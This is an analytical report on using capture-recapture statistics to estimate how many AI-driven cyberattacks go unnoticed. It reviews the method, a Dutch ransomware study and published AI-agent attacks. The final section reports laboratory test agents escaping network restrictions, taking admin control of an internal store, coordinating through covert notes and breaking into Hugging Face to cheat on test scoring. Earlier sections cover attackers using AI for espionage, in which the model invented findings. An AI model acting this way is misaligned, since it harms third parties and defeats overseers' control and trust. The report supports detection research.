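Comparing two separate lists of noticed operations can sometimes show how many are missing from both, which a single list cannot do. The less the operations found by an AI provider and a security firm overlap, the more operations both have probably missed. This method is called *capture-recapture* because biologists catch animals, mark and release them, then count the marked ones in a second catch.

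### Two lists

Suppose list A contains n1 cases, list B contains n2, and m cases are on both. If being on A makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on B, then B should contain the same fraction of A's cases as of all N cases:

m/n1 = n2/N, so N = n1 × n2/m.

Suppose list A has 40 cases and list B has 30, with 10 in common. B contains a quarter of A's cases, so its 30 cases should be a quarter of all cases, which makes the total 120. The two lists together contain 60 different cases, so another 60 are on neither.

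When few cases are shared, this formula tends to give too high a total, and with none it gives infinity. Chapman's correction reduces the problem:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

The corrected formula gives about 115 for the same lists. Geer (2015) recommends it in *The Undiscovered*, a column for security professionals. If someone marks 41 frogs and later finds 6 marked ones among 62, the correction lowers the population estimate from 424 to 377.

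| Cases on both lists | Cases seen | Simple formula | Chapman's correction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 120 | 115 | 70 to 159 |
| 3 | 67 | 400 | 317 | 70 to 564 |
| 0 | 70 | Infinite | 1,270 | Too wide to be useful |

With lists of the same length, seven fewer shared cases roughly triple the estimate. The intervals account only for chance, and errors in the formula's assumptions can matter more.

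### When the assumptions fail

The table shows what happens to the simple formula in invented examples where the true total is always 120.

| Problem | Example | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lists of 40 and 30, 10 shared | 120 |
| B's compilers copy from A | They add 10 more of A's cases | 80 |
| B's compilers avoid A's cases | They drop 5 of the 10 shared cases | 200 |
| Some cases are easier to see | Both lists contain mostly conspicuous cases | 90 |
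| Missed matches | 2 of the 10 shared cases go unrecognised | 150 |
| False matches | 2 pairs of different cases count as the same | 100 |

Copying makes the estimate too low because the extra shared cases make B appear to cover more of the total than it does. Avoidance can happen when a victim who has already called a security firm sees no reason to call the police.

In the fourth example, 60 of the 120 cases are conspicuous and 60 are quiet. List A has 30 conspicuous and 10 quiet cases, and list B has 25 and 5. Even if the lists are independent within each group, they will share about 13 cases, rather than the 10 expected if all cases were equally visible, because both lists include conspicuous cases more often than quiet ones. Estimating each group separately would give the correct totals of 60 and 60, but this requires knowing which group each case belongs to. Unequal visibility usually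 makes the estimate too low. But if A mainly catches noisy criminals and B mainly catches quiet spies, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. The formula still works if only one list favours conspicuous cases.

Slow detection also makes the estimate too low, because older cases have had more time to reach both lists. Suppose operations begin at a constant rate and each list takes an average of 12 months to add one, with exponential delays. After the first year, the estimate is about 20 percent too low. Lists that cover different periods make the estimate too high, because a case from March cannot be on a list that starts in July.

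Entries that are not real cases also raise the estimate if they appear on only one list. The method cannot count operations that have no chance of reaching either list. A second list therefore helps estimate how many operations someone could have noticed, but it does not reveal what share of operations is never noticed.

### Hidden software flaws

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to estimate how many faults remain in a program. Geer describes a 1993 paper by Vander Wiel and Votta, who treated the faults each reviewer found in a software design as a separate list. They tested the method on simulated reviews because they could not control the difficulty of finding each fault or the skill of each reviewer in real ones. They advised grouping faults that are about equally hard to find and estimating each group separately, provided that more than one reviewer finds some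 of the faults in every group.

Like Rescorla before him, Geer asked whether security flaws are so numerous that fixing one makes no difference. He knew of nobody who had applied capture-recapture to zero-days. He suggested hiring three or more independent teams to attack the same system, or giving the same code to several firms that check software for flaws.

He also described a method that needs only one team. If a search removes 78 frogs from a pond and an equally long search then finds 57, the first search took about 27 percent of the frogs, so there were about 290 to start with. But the method doesn't work if people keep finding flaws at a steady rate, as Rescorla's data suggested they might, because it relies on later searches finding fewer.

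The arithmetic is simple but easy to get wrong. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* gives an example in which a company's engineers find 40 bugs, outsiders find 20, and 4 are on both lists. The article's formula gives a total of 200 bugs, but the worked answer is 100 because the author divided the number of shared bugs by the length of the wrong list.

Some cases are easier to find than others, which skews these estimates even when the same searcher repeats a search. The security company Snyk (2026) had AI models check the same code five times under identical conditions. Of 161 findings not on its reference list, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Some of the 80 may be false alarms, which would make an estimate of the undiscovered flaws too high, but the large differences in how easy flaws are to find would make it too low.

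Without overlapping lists, researchers can estimate the number of flaws in a program from its size. Llansó and McNeil, in *Estimating Software Vulnerability Counts in the Context of Cyber Risk Assessments*, multiplied lines of code by a typical rate of mistakes and assumed that 1 percent of mistakes are security flaws. For Windows 2000 this gave 630 flaws, of which they treated 86 as known. Unknown flaws outnumbered known ones in four of their five scenarios, but these estimates depend heavily on the assumed 1 percent.

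### Three or more lists

With three lists, a case can be on any one of them, on any pair, on all three or on none. Researchers can count every group except the last. They usually fit a *log-linear model*, which predicts the size of each group from the length of the lists and from how strongly each pair is related. The model can therefore allow for some copying or avoidance. It still has to assume that the relation between any two lists is the same for cases on the third list as for cases not on it. If the model allows every pair to be related, the estimate is

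unseen cases = (on all three × only A × only B × only C) / (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C).

Researchers cannot test the remaining assumption with the data, because they would need to know the number of unseen cases. They also have to choose which pairs of lists to treat as related, and this choice can change the estimate substantially.

Estimates of modern slavery have drawn criticism for this reason. The British government published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Silverman, the statistician who produced it from six lists, later re-examined the method in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019). He found that a small proportion of the possible models produced rather different estimates, and that other ways of choosing a model might select one of these. He developed a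 Bayesian approach that gave stable results on the examples he tried.

Stable results can still be wrong. In *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Binette and Steorts (2021) describe a long-standing controversy over the assumptions and accuracy of these estimates. They tested the methods on subsets of the slavery data for which the true total was known. One way to do this is to treat everyone on one list as the whole population, then check whether estimates from the other lists recover its size.

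A more cautious approach is to estimate a minimum. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound from the number of cases on exactly one list, f1, and on exactly two, f2. For k lists it is

unseen cases ≥ (k − 1)/k × f1²/(2 × f2).

If all cases were equally visible, the number of unseen cases would equal this figure. Unequal visibility can only increase that number, because the cases that are hardest to see are the most likely to be on no list. The figure is therefore a lower bound, provided the lists are independent and about equally long. Copying between lists makes the bound lower than it needs to be, and one list that is much longer than the others can push it above the true number.

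These methods can also count events. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate both how many incidents at sea went unreported and how many people died in them. Estimating operations and victims separately would also be useful for AI misuse, because one operation can have hundreds of victims.

### Ransomware attacks in the Netherlands

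*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) applies the method to a crime that AI agents could also commit. The researchers collected attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022 from three sources:

- Police reports, which contained 434 attacks after the researchers removed attempts and attacks on individuals.
- One Dutch incident-response company, which had helped 69 victims in the country.
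- Leak pages, the websites where attackers name victims who have not paid. Of 9,200 entries, 61 were Dutch.

Matching attacks by the victim's name and company size left 477 different attacks. The sources have different gaps, because small companies often cannot afford an incident-response firm, and a victim who pays quickly may never appear on a leak page.

| Company size | On at least one list | Estimated unseen, with 95% interval | Estimated total | Share on at least one list | Share on the police list |
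|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, over 250 employees | 57 | 81 (55–123) | 138 | 41% | 35% |
| Medium, 51–250 | 88 | 131 (98–190) | 219 | 40% | 34% |
| Small, up to 50 | 332 | 2,373 (1,273–7,057) | 2,705 | 12% | 11% |

The three lists together contain 41 percent of attacks on large companies and 40 percent of attacks on medium ones. The researchers describe these figures as the shares that victims reported to the police, but the police shares in their own overlap table are about 35 and 34 percent. The researchers consider the estimate for small companies unreliable.

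The results for larger companies also depend on the model. The chosen model assumes no direct relation between police reports and leak pages, but victims who refuse to pay may be more likely both to call the police and to appear on a leak page. Allowing for this relation doubles the estimate of unseen attacks to 169 for large companies and 274 for medium ones, which would mean that only about a quarter of attacks are on any list. Each version scores better on one of two standard measures of model quality. The researchers attribute this instability to the small companies and found that leaving them out gave almost the same results as the chosen model, 81 and 130.

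The underlying counts are very small. When applied to each company size separately, the formula that allows every pair of lists to be related gives zero unseen attacks on large companies, infinitely many on medium ones and about 33,000 on small ones. The first result is zero because no large victim was on the incident-response list alone. The second is infinite because every medium-sized victim on both the incident-response list and a leak page was also on the police list.

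The police list allows the kind of check that Binette and Steorts used. If we treat the attacks on it as the whole population, an estimate from the other two lists should match the number of attacks on the police list.

| Company size | Police cases on the incident-response list | Police cases on leak pages | On both | Chapman's estimate | True number of police cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 10 | 2 | 39 | 48 |
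| Medium | 15 | 14 | 2 | 79 | 75 |
| Small | 9 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 303 |

The estimates are good for large and medium companies, but that could be luck, since each is based on only two shared cases. For small companies, the method misses 96 percent of the attacks. The few small victims on a leak page were mostly the same ones that had hired the incident-response company, so the overlap made the lists look nearly complete.

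The researchers also concluded that their results agree with a Statistics Netherlands survey of companies, but they compared their risk over four years with the survey's risk for a single year.

| Company size | Study, four years | Study, per year | Survey, average of 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5.3% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Medium | 2.2% | 0.6% | 1.9% |

The survey's annual rates are about two and a half to three times as high as the study's. Even if all the estimated attacks had happened in 2021 and 2022, the study's rates would be only about 2.7 and 1.1 percent a year.

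The researchers suggest that the survey may include attempted attacks and companies affected through a supplier. That is plausible, because about 48 percent of large victims in the survey said they had told the police, which would be roughly 40 companies a year, while the police list has only 48 large companies in four years. The survey therefore does not confirm the estimate, but it may not refute it either, because the two probably count different things.

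### AI incident databases as lists

The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are public databases that collect AI incidents of all kinds, from chatbot harms to fraud. All three depend heavily on the same news coverage, which makes them less suitable for estimating unseen cases from their overlap. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) were able to represent each of 9,705 entries from the three databases by a media article.

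*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared how two incident databases work. Volunteers send reports to the AI Incident Database, where human editors review them. The OECD monitor uses software to group news articles into incidents. When the paper was written, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor had 9,218. Because the OECD monitor processes articles in four-day windows, a later story about an old incident can become a new entry. The AI Incident Database sometimes puts several related events in one entry.

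Researchers can remove many of these duplicates. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) screened the OECD entries for actual harm and merged all three databases into 9,001 incidents up to September 2026. Merging also shows which incidents the databases share, but an estimate based on this overlap would at best cover incidents likely to reach the news. Even for those, it would probably be too low, because dramatic cases reported in English are more likely to enter every database.

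There are hardly any entries to compare for AI-driven attacks. Mengesha and colleagues searched for data breaches at large financial firms in which the attackers used AI. For the year to October 2025, they found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database and four in the OECD monitor. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 14 if the lists share no cases, about 6 or 7 if they share one, and 4 if they share two. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that public evidence could not show whether such breaches were even becoming more common.

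### Trying the method on AI-driven operations

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents. The closest attempt, Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), counts the actions of a single AI system. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while repeatedly interrupting the two logs that tracked them. On average, about 7 percent of the actions were missing from both logs and from a third source, a record of what had changed by the end of the session.

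Theodoro could check the estimates because the experiment had a complete hidden record. With all three sources, the 95 percent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 test runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs Theodoro excluded for technical faults are counted as failures. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low in runs of about 300 to 350 actions. The same interruption had affected both logs, so many actions were missing from both.

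In an earlier simulation, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that the end record could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 19 percent of the time but was barely wider, so the result did not reveal the error. Theodoro concludes that researchers must judge such an estimate by examining how the logs work.

Lists of AI-driven operations do much worse on that test than the experiment's logs. They include records from *decoy systems*, which defenders set up to attract attackers and record what they do.

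| List | What one entry is | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers' misuse reports | An account or group using the provider's models | Victims usually unnamed; downloaded models missing |
| Incident-response firms' cases | A break-in at a client | Clients confidential; AI use often unrecognised |
| Decoy systems | An attack on a decoy | No real victim to match; attackers who choose specific targets missing |
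| Victims' filings | A breach that a company discloses | Usually no information on AI use |
| Public incident databases | An event in the news | Many entries copied from the other lists |

The first obstacle is that outsiders cannot match cases across reports. Anthropic did not name the organisations that GTG-1002 attacked, and Mandiant publishes its cases mainly as statistics. The units differ too. Mengesha and colleagues cite a Verizon report that covers more than 22,000 data breaches and 793 people or groups who misused Anthropic's models. One attacker may be behind dozens of those breaches or none, so nobody can count the overlap between the two figures.

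The second obstacle is that some sources copy from others. GTG-1002 is in both Anthropic's report and MITRE's catalogue, but only because Anthropic detected it and published its findings. Counting this as two independent sightings would make the estimate of unseen cases too low. The same problem arises when a provider warns a victim, who may then call an incident-response firm or file a report.

The third obstacle is that the known overlap is close to zero. Responders at Sophos, for example, verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker in a year. There may be many AI-driven operations, with each observer seeing a different small part of them, in which case a high estimate would be right. Or responders may be investigating some of the same break-ins as AI providers but attributing them to people, in which case the missed matches would make the estimate too high.

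Companies' own filings are unlikely to supply the missing cases. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies that provided or used the AI systems reported fewer than 2 percent of these incidents.

Even good lists would need many cases. If two independent lists each contained a tenth of all operations, about 1,000 operations would have to exist for 10 to appear on both. The 95 percent interval for the total number of operations would still run from about 460 to 1,390.

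### Fields that would make an estimate possible

The databases do not yet record the same information. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found different data fields in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, and *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common format. To estimate unseen operations, the organisations that keep the lists would need to share at least these fields:

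| Field | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| A coded identifier for each victim | Confidential names |
| Server addresses and fingerprints of malicious files | Missed and false matches |
| An identifier linking all victims of one operation | Different units |
| Dates of the first harmful act and of detection | Different periods and delays |
| How investigators know that an AI was involved, and what it did | Different definitions |
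| Who noticed first, and who told whom | Copying |

Research on hidden populations already uses similar coded identifiers. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size with Anonymity* (2017) describes surveys in which participants identify each person they know by a code based on that person's phone number and personal characteristics, so researchers can match the codes without learning anyone's name. For AI operations, the code could combine a victim's web address with the month of the attack. Since anyone could calculate such codes for every large company and look up the matches, a trusted third party would have to add a secret key.

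Some proposals for incident reporting would help. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* recommends consistent measures of harm in mandatory US reports on cyber incidents and a single federal body to collect them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reports of AI incidents. The two kinds of report could serve as the two lists, but companies that have already filed a mandatory report might not file a voluntary one, which would make the estimate too high.

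A smaller comparison would not require knowing how many AI-driven break-ins incident-response firms have handled. Suppose an AI provider supplied coded identifiers for 40 companies that AI agents had broken into, and the firms found 6 of them among all their clients. Leaving aside any victims the provider had warned, the firms would have seen 15 percent of these break-ins, whether or not they had recognised the AI. This would measure how often such firms come across these operations, which is otherwise a guess, but it would not give the total number of operations.

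## How deliberate AI-driven attacks have come to light

Published accounts of AI-driven attacks are too few to show how many others exist, but they show how the known ones were found. Investigators have recognised the AI's involvement mostly from evidence left where the AI was running, such as an AI provider's records or an attacker's unprotected server, and less from evidence on the networks under attack.

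### Covert AI comments on Reddit

The earliest case was an experiment in persuasion. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people ask others to argue against their opinions. They did not tell the members or the moderators.

The AI wrote more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people, including a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a second model first predicted the recipient's age, gender and political views from their earlier posts. The researchers supervised the operation, checking each comment for harmful content.

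The moderators learned of the experiment and its use of AI only when the researchers told them in March 2025, and they informed the members on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer said afterwards that the company had detected many of the fake accounts. If Reddit's staff recognised the accounts as a covert campaign at the time, the detection delay was shorter than four months.

The researchers disclosed the accounts themselves after four months, so the moderators would have taken at least that long to notice them, and nobody knows how much longer. Together the accounts posted about 14 comments a day, which a few enthusiastic people could have managed, so their posting rate did not reveal them.

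### GTG-1002

By mid-2025, criminals were using AI agents to break into computer systems. In June, Anthropic identified an attacker who had used Claude for what the company called "vibe hacking", though a person still directed the work. In mid-September, Anthropic detected GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against roughly 30 organisations, and it published its account in November.

The operators chose the targets, which included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It could stop and resume work over several days. In one database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

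The operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The volume of activity over time exposed them. At the peak, Claude was handling several requests per second, more than a person could have typed.

Anthropic gives no date for the first break-in, but the attackers relied on Claude Code, which the company first released in February 2025. The AI-run part of the campaign therefore went unnoticed for at most about seven months, and possibly only days.

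Anthropic closed the attackers' Claude accounts and notified affected organisations, but people may have stayed in some of the networks. The company found signs that the group had handed over its access to other teams for longer-term work.

Several security experts doubted the account. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had published no server addresses or file fingerprints that would have helped other defenders search their own records. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second and was changed to say there were thousands of requests, often several per second.

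Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check its results, which the company called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work also depends on what is measured. In the two sequences for which Anthropic gives times, people accounted for about 3 to 5 percent of the working time. But their share of the important decisions was much larger, because they chose the targets and decided when to attack, when to use stolen passwords and what to keep.

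These objections mostly concern how autonomous and how new the campaign was. They matter less for detection, because a provider could notice thousands of suspicious requests whether Claude did 50 or 90 percent of the work.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal group broke into an organisation's cloud servers and set up AI agents there, according to CyberInsider. The agents searched other organisations' systems for flaws and collected credentials, such as passwords and access keys. They managed the searches and fixed errors without continuous human input. The group built the system and stole thousands of credentials with it in less than six hours.

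Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) made the case public on 8 September 2026, between 70 and 160 days after the theft. That delay was at least 280 times as long as the theft itself.

CyberInsider does not say who first noticed the attack, or when. Google drew on Mandiant's investigations, its own tracking of attackers and activity detected on its platforms. The agents followed written instructions stored in files, and anyone who found such files on the hijacked servers would know an AI was involved. The organisations whose credentials were stolen had much less evidence, because the traffic came from a legitimate company's addresses.

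Google did not consider this attack fully autonomous. At that point it had not seen attackers use AI to find and exploit zero-days from start to finish against real targets.

Google also discovered another AI system, called Recon, through the attackers' own exposed server. Recon gathered information about possible targets, and a later version organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen credentials.

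### Other cases from September and October 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers operations that the company tracked through the use of its models. They include those of the Russian espionage group and the hacktivist who spent a month using other people's keys. That month is one of the few published durations for AI misuse, but it measures how long the campaign ran, not how long it took anyone to notice.

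In the same month, Spain's data protection agency revealed what it described as the country's first data breach by an AI agent. The agent allegedly logged in, found a flaw and reached personal data, and the agency was investigating (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). Victims' breach reports usually contain no information about AI, but this case shows that they can occasionally reveal an AI-driven attack. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) cover the same incident.

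In the summer of 2026, a Symantec decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service caught another agent. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) explains that the agent was looking for other people's AI models to run on, which would have saved its operators money and kept them anonymous. When it tried to use the decoy, it sent its full instructions. These allowed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval and included about 74 tools for finding targets, stealing data and controlling hijacked machines.

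The decoy did not run any of those tools. The capture showed Symantec what the agent was built to do, but not how many victims it had already attacked. Symantec published its findings on 21 October.

### The first attack run from end to end

On 16 November 2026, Google described an attack that its analysts believe was the first run entirely by AI. Russian-speaking hackers had built a system, which Google calls exploit_agent, that looked for software flaws with recently published fixes. It then attacked computers whose owners had not installed the fixes.

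Google's researchers found the system and data stolen from victims on an exposed server. Otto reports that the data pointed to attacks on French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, and neither Otto nor Matthews gives a date for the first attack or the discovery.

The files included a script that deleted other attackers' back doors from hacked websites. If two groups break into the same site, the second could therefore destroy the evidence of the first, increasing the share of operations that nobody notices.

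Accounts of Google's findings differ on how much people were involved. Otto writes that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's analysts placed the overall threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator. According to InternetUA's *Google попередила про появу повністю автономних кібератак із використанням ШІ* (2026), Google expected simple attacks with little or no human involvement to appear within three months. That forecast would be odd if such an attack had already happened.

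The accounts are compatible if the human operator only set up and started the system and the forecast is about when such attacks will become common. Someone had to give the system API keys. Under the definition used so far, starting a system and leaving it to attack counts as autonomous AI misuse.

Eight days later, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026). The team had tracked several campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to break into different kinds of computer systems. The agents used standard tools but left distinct traces.

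### The missing dates

The table shows the cases these accounts describe in the most detail. A question mark means that none of the sources (Anthropic, CyberInsider, Poireault, Otto and Matthews) gives the information.

| Case | First harmful act | First noticed | Made public | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment | November 2024 | March 2025, by the moderators | 26 April 2025 | The researchers told them |
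| GTG-1002 | ? | Mid-September 2025, by Anthropic | November 2025 | Sustained activity on Claude |
| Six-hour credential theft | April to June 2026 | ? | 8 September 2026 | ? |
| Agent in Symantec's decoy | ? | Summer 2026, by Symantec | 21 October 2026 | It sent its instructions to the decoy |
| exploit_agent | ? | ?, by Google | 16 November 2026 | An exposed server |

Only the Zurich experiment has both a start date and a detection date, and the researchers supplied both. These cases therefore give no exact detection delay for any AI-driven break-in, only upper limits of about seven months for GTG-1002 and 160 days for the six-hour theft.

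Investigators may not give the date an attack began because the victim's logs are gone or because they want to protect the victim. An AI provider could often fill part of this gap, without naming anyone, by publishing the date of an account's first harmful request. That would show how long the provider took to notice the misuse.

Publication adds further delay. Anthropic took about two months to publish its account of GTG-1002, and Symantec took somewhere between one and five months. If such delays are typical, many attacks that observers noticed in autumn 2026 were still missing from public reports in early December.

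### What decoy systems have caught

Decoys can find AI agents without help from a victim or an AI provider. In October 2024 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, put a deliberately vulnerable server online to look for them. Reworr and Volkov explain in *LLM Agent Honeypot* that the server gave visitors small tests, and that their answers and reaction times helped to distinguish AI agents from people and ordinary attack programs.

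By April 2025, according to MIT Technology Review, the decoy had recorded more than 11 million access attempts. The researchers had identified eight possible AI agents behind these attempts and confirmed two. They suspected both were experiments by people who had told an agent to hack something interesting.

Two agents in about six months is so few that chance alone leaves the underlying average uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 7 agents over that period. AI's share of attackers could also be much larger than two in 11 million attempts suggests, because one ordinary program can make millions of attempts. The researchers could also have missed agents that failed the tests or did not respond to them.

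Symantec's decoy recorded over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Poireault does not report how many came from AI agents, so the two studies cannot show whether agents became more common between 2025 and 2026. The decoys also attracted different visitors, because Palisade's server looked like a target, while Symantec's looked like a model that an agent could use to attack someone else.

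Decoys work best against attackers who try every system they can reach. If 100 of a million systems are decoys, an agent that tries them all will touch a decoy, but one that attacks 30 at random has only a 0.3 percent chance of doing so. The chance was even lower for GTG-1002, whose operators picked real organisations as targets. Even if decoys caught no AI spies for years, that would be almost no evidence that AI espionage is rare.

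### Why AI-run operations might be noticed sooner

AI agents make many mistakes, and each failed attempt can trigger an alarm. Matthews reports that some of the AI-generated exploits Google examined did not work. Otto reports that after the makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

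But this noise helps defenders less if many agents are attacking at once. Suppose a security team receives 100 alerts a day and has time to check 50, chosen at random. If a careful human intruder triggers one alert, the team has a 50 percent chance of checking it. If an AI agent triggers ten of the 100, the team will almost certainly check at least one. But if other agents push the daily total to 1,000, the chance of checking at least one of those ten falls to 40 percent, which is lower than the chance of checking the human intruder's single alert was.

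Using an AI model also creates evidence that a human attacker would not leave. Who can see it depends on where the model runs.

| Where the attacker gets the AI | Who else might notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An account with an AI provider | The provider | GTG-1002 |
| A stolen key | The provider, or the key's owner when the bill arrives | The hacktivist in Anthropic's September report |
| Someone else's unprotected AI service | The owner of the service | The agent in Symantec's decoy |
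| A downloaded model on the attacker's own machines | Usually nobody | Part of exploit_agent, if the hackers ran it on their own machines |

Matthews reports that some companies faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and up to $1 million in total, after attackers used their cloud accounts to run AI. At $100,000 a day, charges would take ten days to reach $1 million, so even very expensive misuse can probably continue for a while before anyone stops it.

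### Why AI-run operations might stay hidden longer

Attackers can avoid providers' monitoring altogether by using *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a group linked to China that Google suspects of running such a model on hijacked cloud servers. The servers' owner might notice the extra computing costs, but no AI company would see the requests. exploit_agent used both commercial and locally run models, so a provider could have seen only part of its work.

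Speed also helps attackers. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told The Hacker News that criminals will be drawn to attacks "that are faster than we can respond to." A six-hour theft can be over before anyone reads the first alert. After that, the attacker leaves no new traces, so investigators have to rely on stored records to find the theft.

Suppose an attack has a 5 percent chance of being discovered each day, for as long as any evidence of it remains in the logs.

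| Attack | Chance of discovery, logs kept for 7 days | Chance of discovery, logs kept for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run theft lasting six hours | about 30% | about 99% |
| Human intrusion lasting 14 days | about 66% | more than 99% |

With seven-day logs, defenders miss most of the fast, AI-run thefts. They find any others within about a week, but take up to three weeks to find some of the human intrusions. The published delays would make the AI-run thefts look easier to detect, even though defenders missed more of them.

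Victims may also be unable to tell that an AI attacked them. The agents in GTG-1002 and in Unit 42's cases mostly used ordinary tools, and Matthews quotes Hultquist as saying that attackers were mostly exploiting known flaws, only faster and on a larger scale. The distinct traces that Dekel and Fakterman found show that investigators can sometimes recognise an agent from its behaviour, provided they know what to look for and keep detailed enough records.

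### Which effect is larger

How long an AI-driven attack can run unnoticed probably depends on the kind of operation. A careless agent that attacks thousands of systems through a commercial AI model is likely to come to light sooner than a careful human intruder, because the provider can see its requests and its many failed attempts give defenders and decoys more chances to catch it.

None of those advantages applies to an espionage agent that runs on a downloaded model and attacks a few chosen targets. There is no good reason to expect it to stay hidden for less time than the human spies in Mandiant's data, who went unnoticed for a median of 122 days.

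Even when victims notice an attack, exposed servers are an unreliable way to find out that an AI carried it out. If, purely for illustration, one in ten groups left its server exposed and researchers found half of those servers, they would find only about one in 20 of the systems in use. The groups that secure their servers are also the most likely to hide their other traces well.

These judgements rest on how the attacks work, because nobody has published enough dated cases to compare AI-run operations with human ones. If delays before detection are roughly exponentially distributed, comparing about 17 AI-run operations with known start and detection dates to the hundreds of human intrusions that Mandiant investigates each year would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a twofold difference in the mean delay. The comparison would also have to correct for right truncation, because operations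 that have not yet been detected are missing from the data.

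## AI intrusions that laboratories found in their own tests

In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of real organisations, although nobody had told them to attack those targets. The laboratories had stored detailed records of what the models did, so it is possible to work out when each intrusion began, which is unknown for most deliberate attacks, and how long it went unnoticed. Because these intrusions were unintended, they are weak evidence of how often criminals use AI.

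### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training and testing agents in an environment that was supposed to restrict their internet access. The agents got their software from Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Some tasks were impossible because they depended on files the agents could not reach, and agents began looking for ways around the restrictions.

Even with complete logs, the start date depends on which act counts as the start. The main text of OpenAI's technical report begins its account on 8 May, when an agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file there. A table at the end dates the first file agents wrote there to 20 April. In a conference talk, OpenAI staff traced the incident's origins to 7 May, according to Fortune (2026).

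By mid-May agents were leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and on 26 May some reached the internet through it. OpenAI's staff then saw signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the notes, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
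- On 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it crash. The next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it.

OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the flaws the agents had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' notes. By the end of 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board by a different method.

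*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used this board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, according to The Record. The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines within 13 hours of first running code on one of the company's machines.

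Hugging Face detected the break-in during the week of 13 July, using a language model to pick out real threats from its security alerts. When it told the public on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

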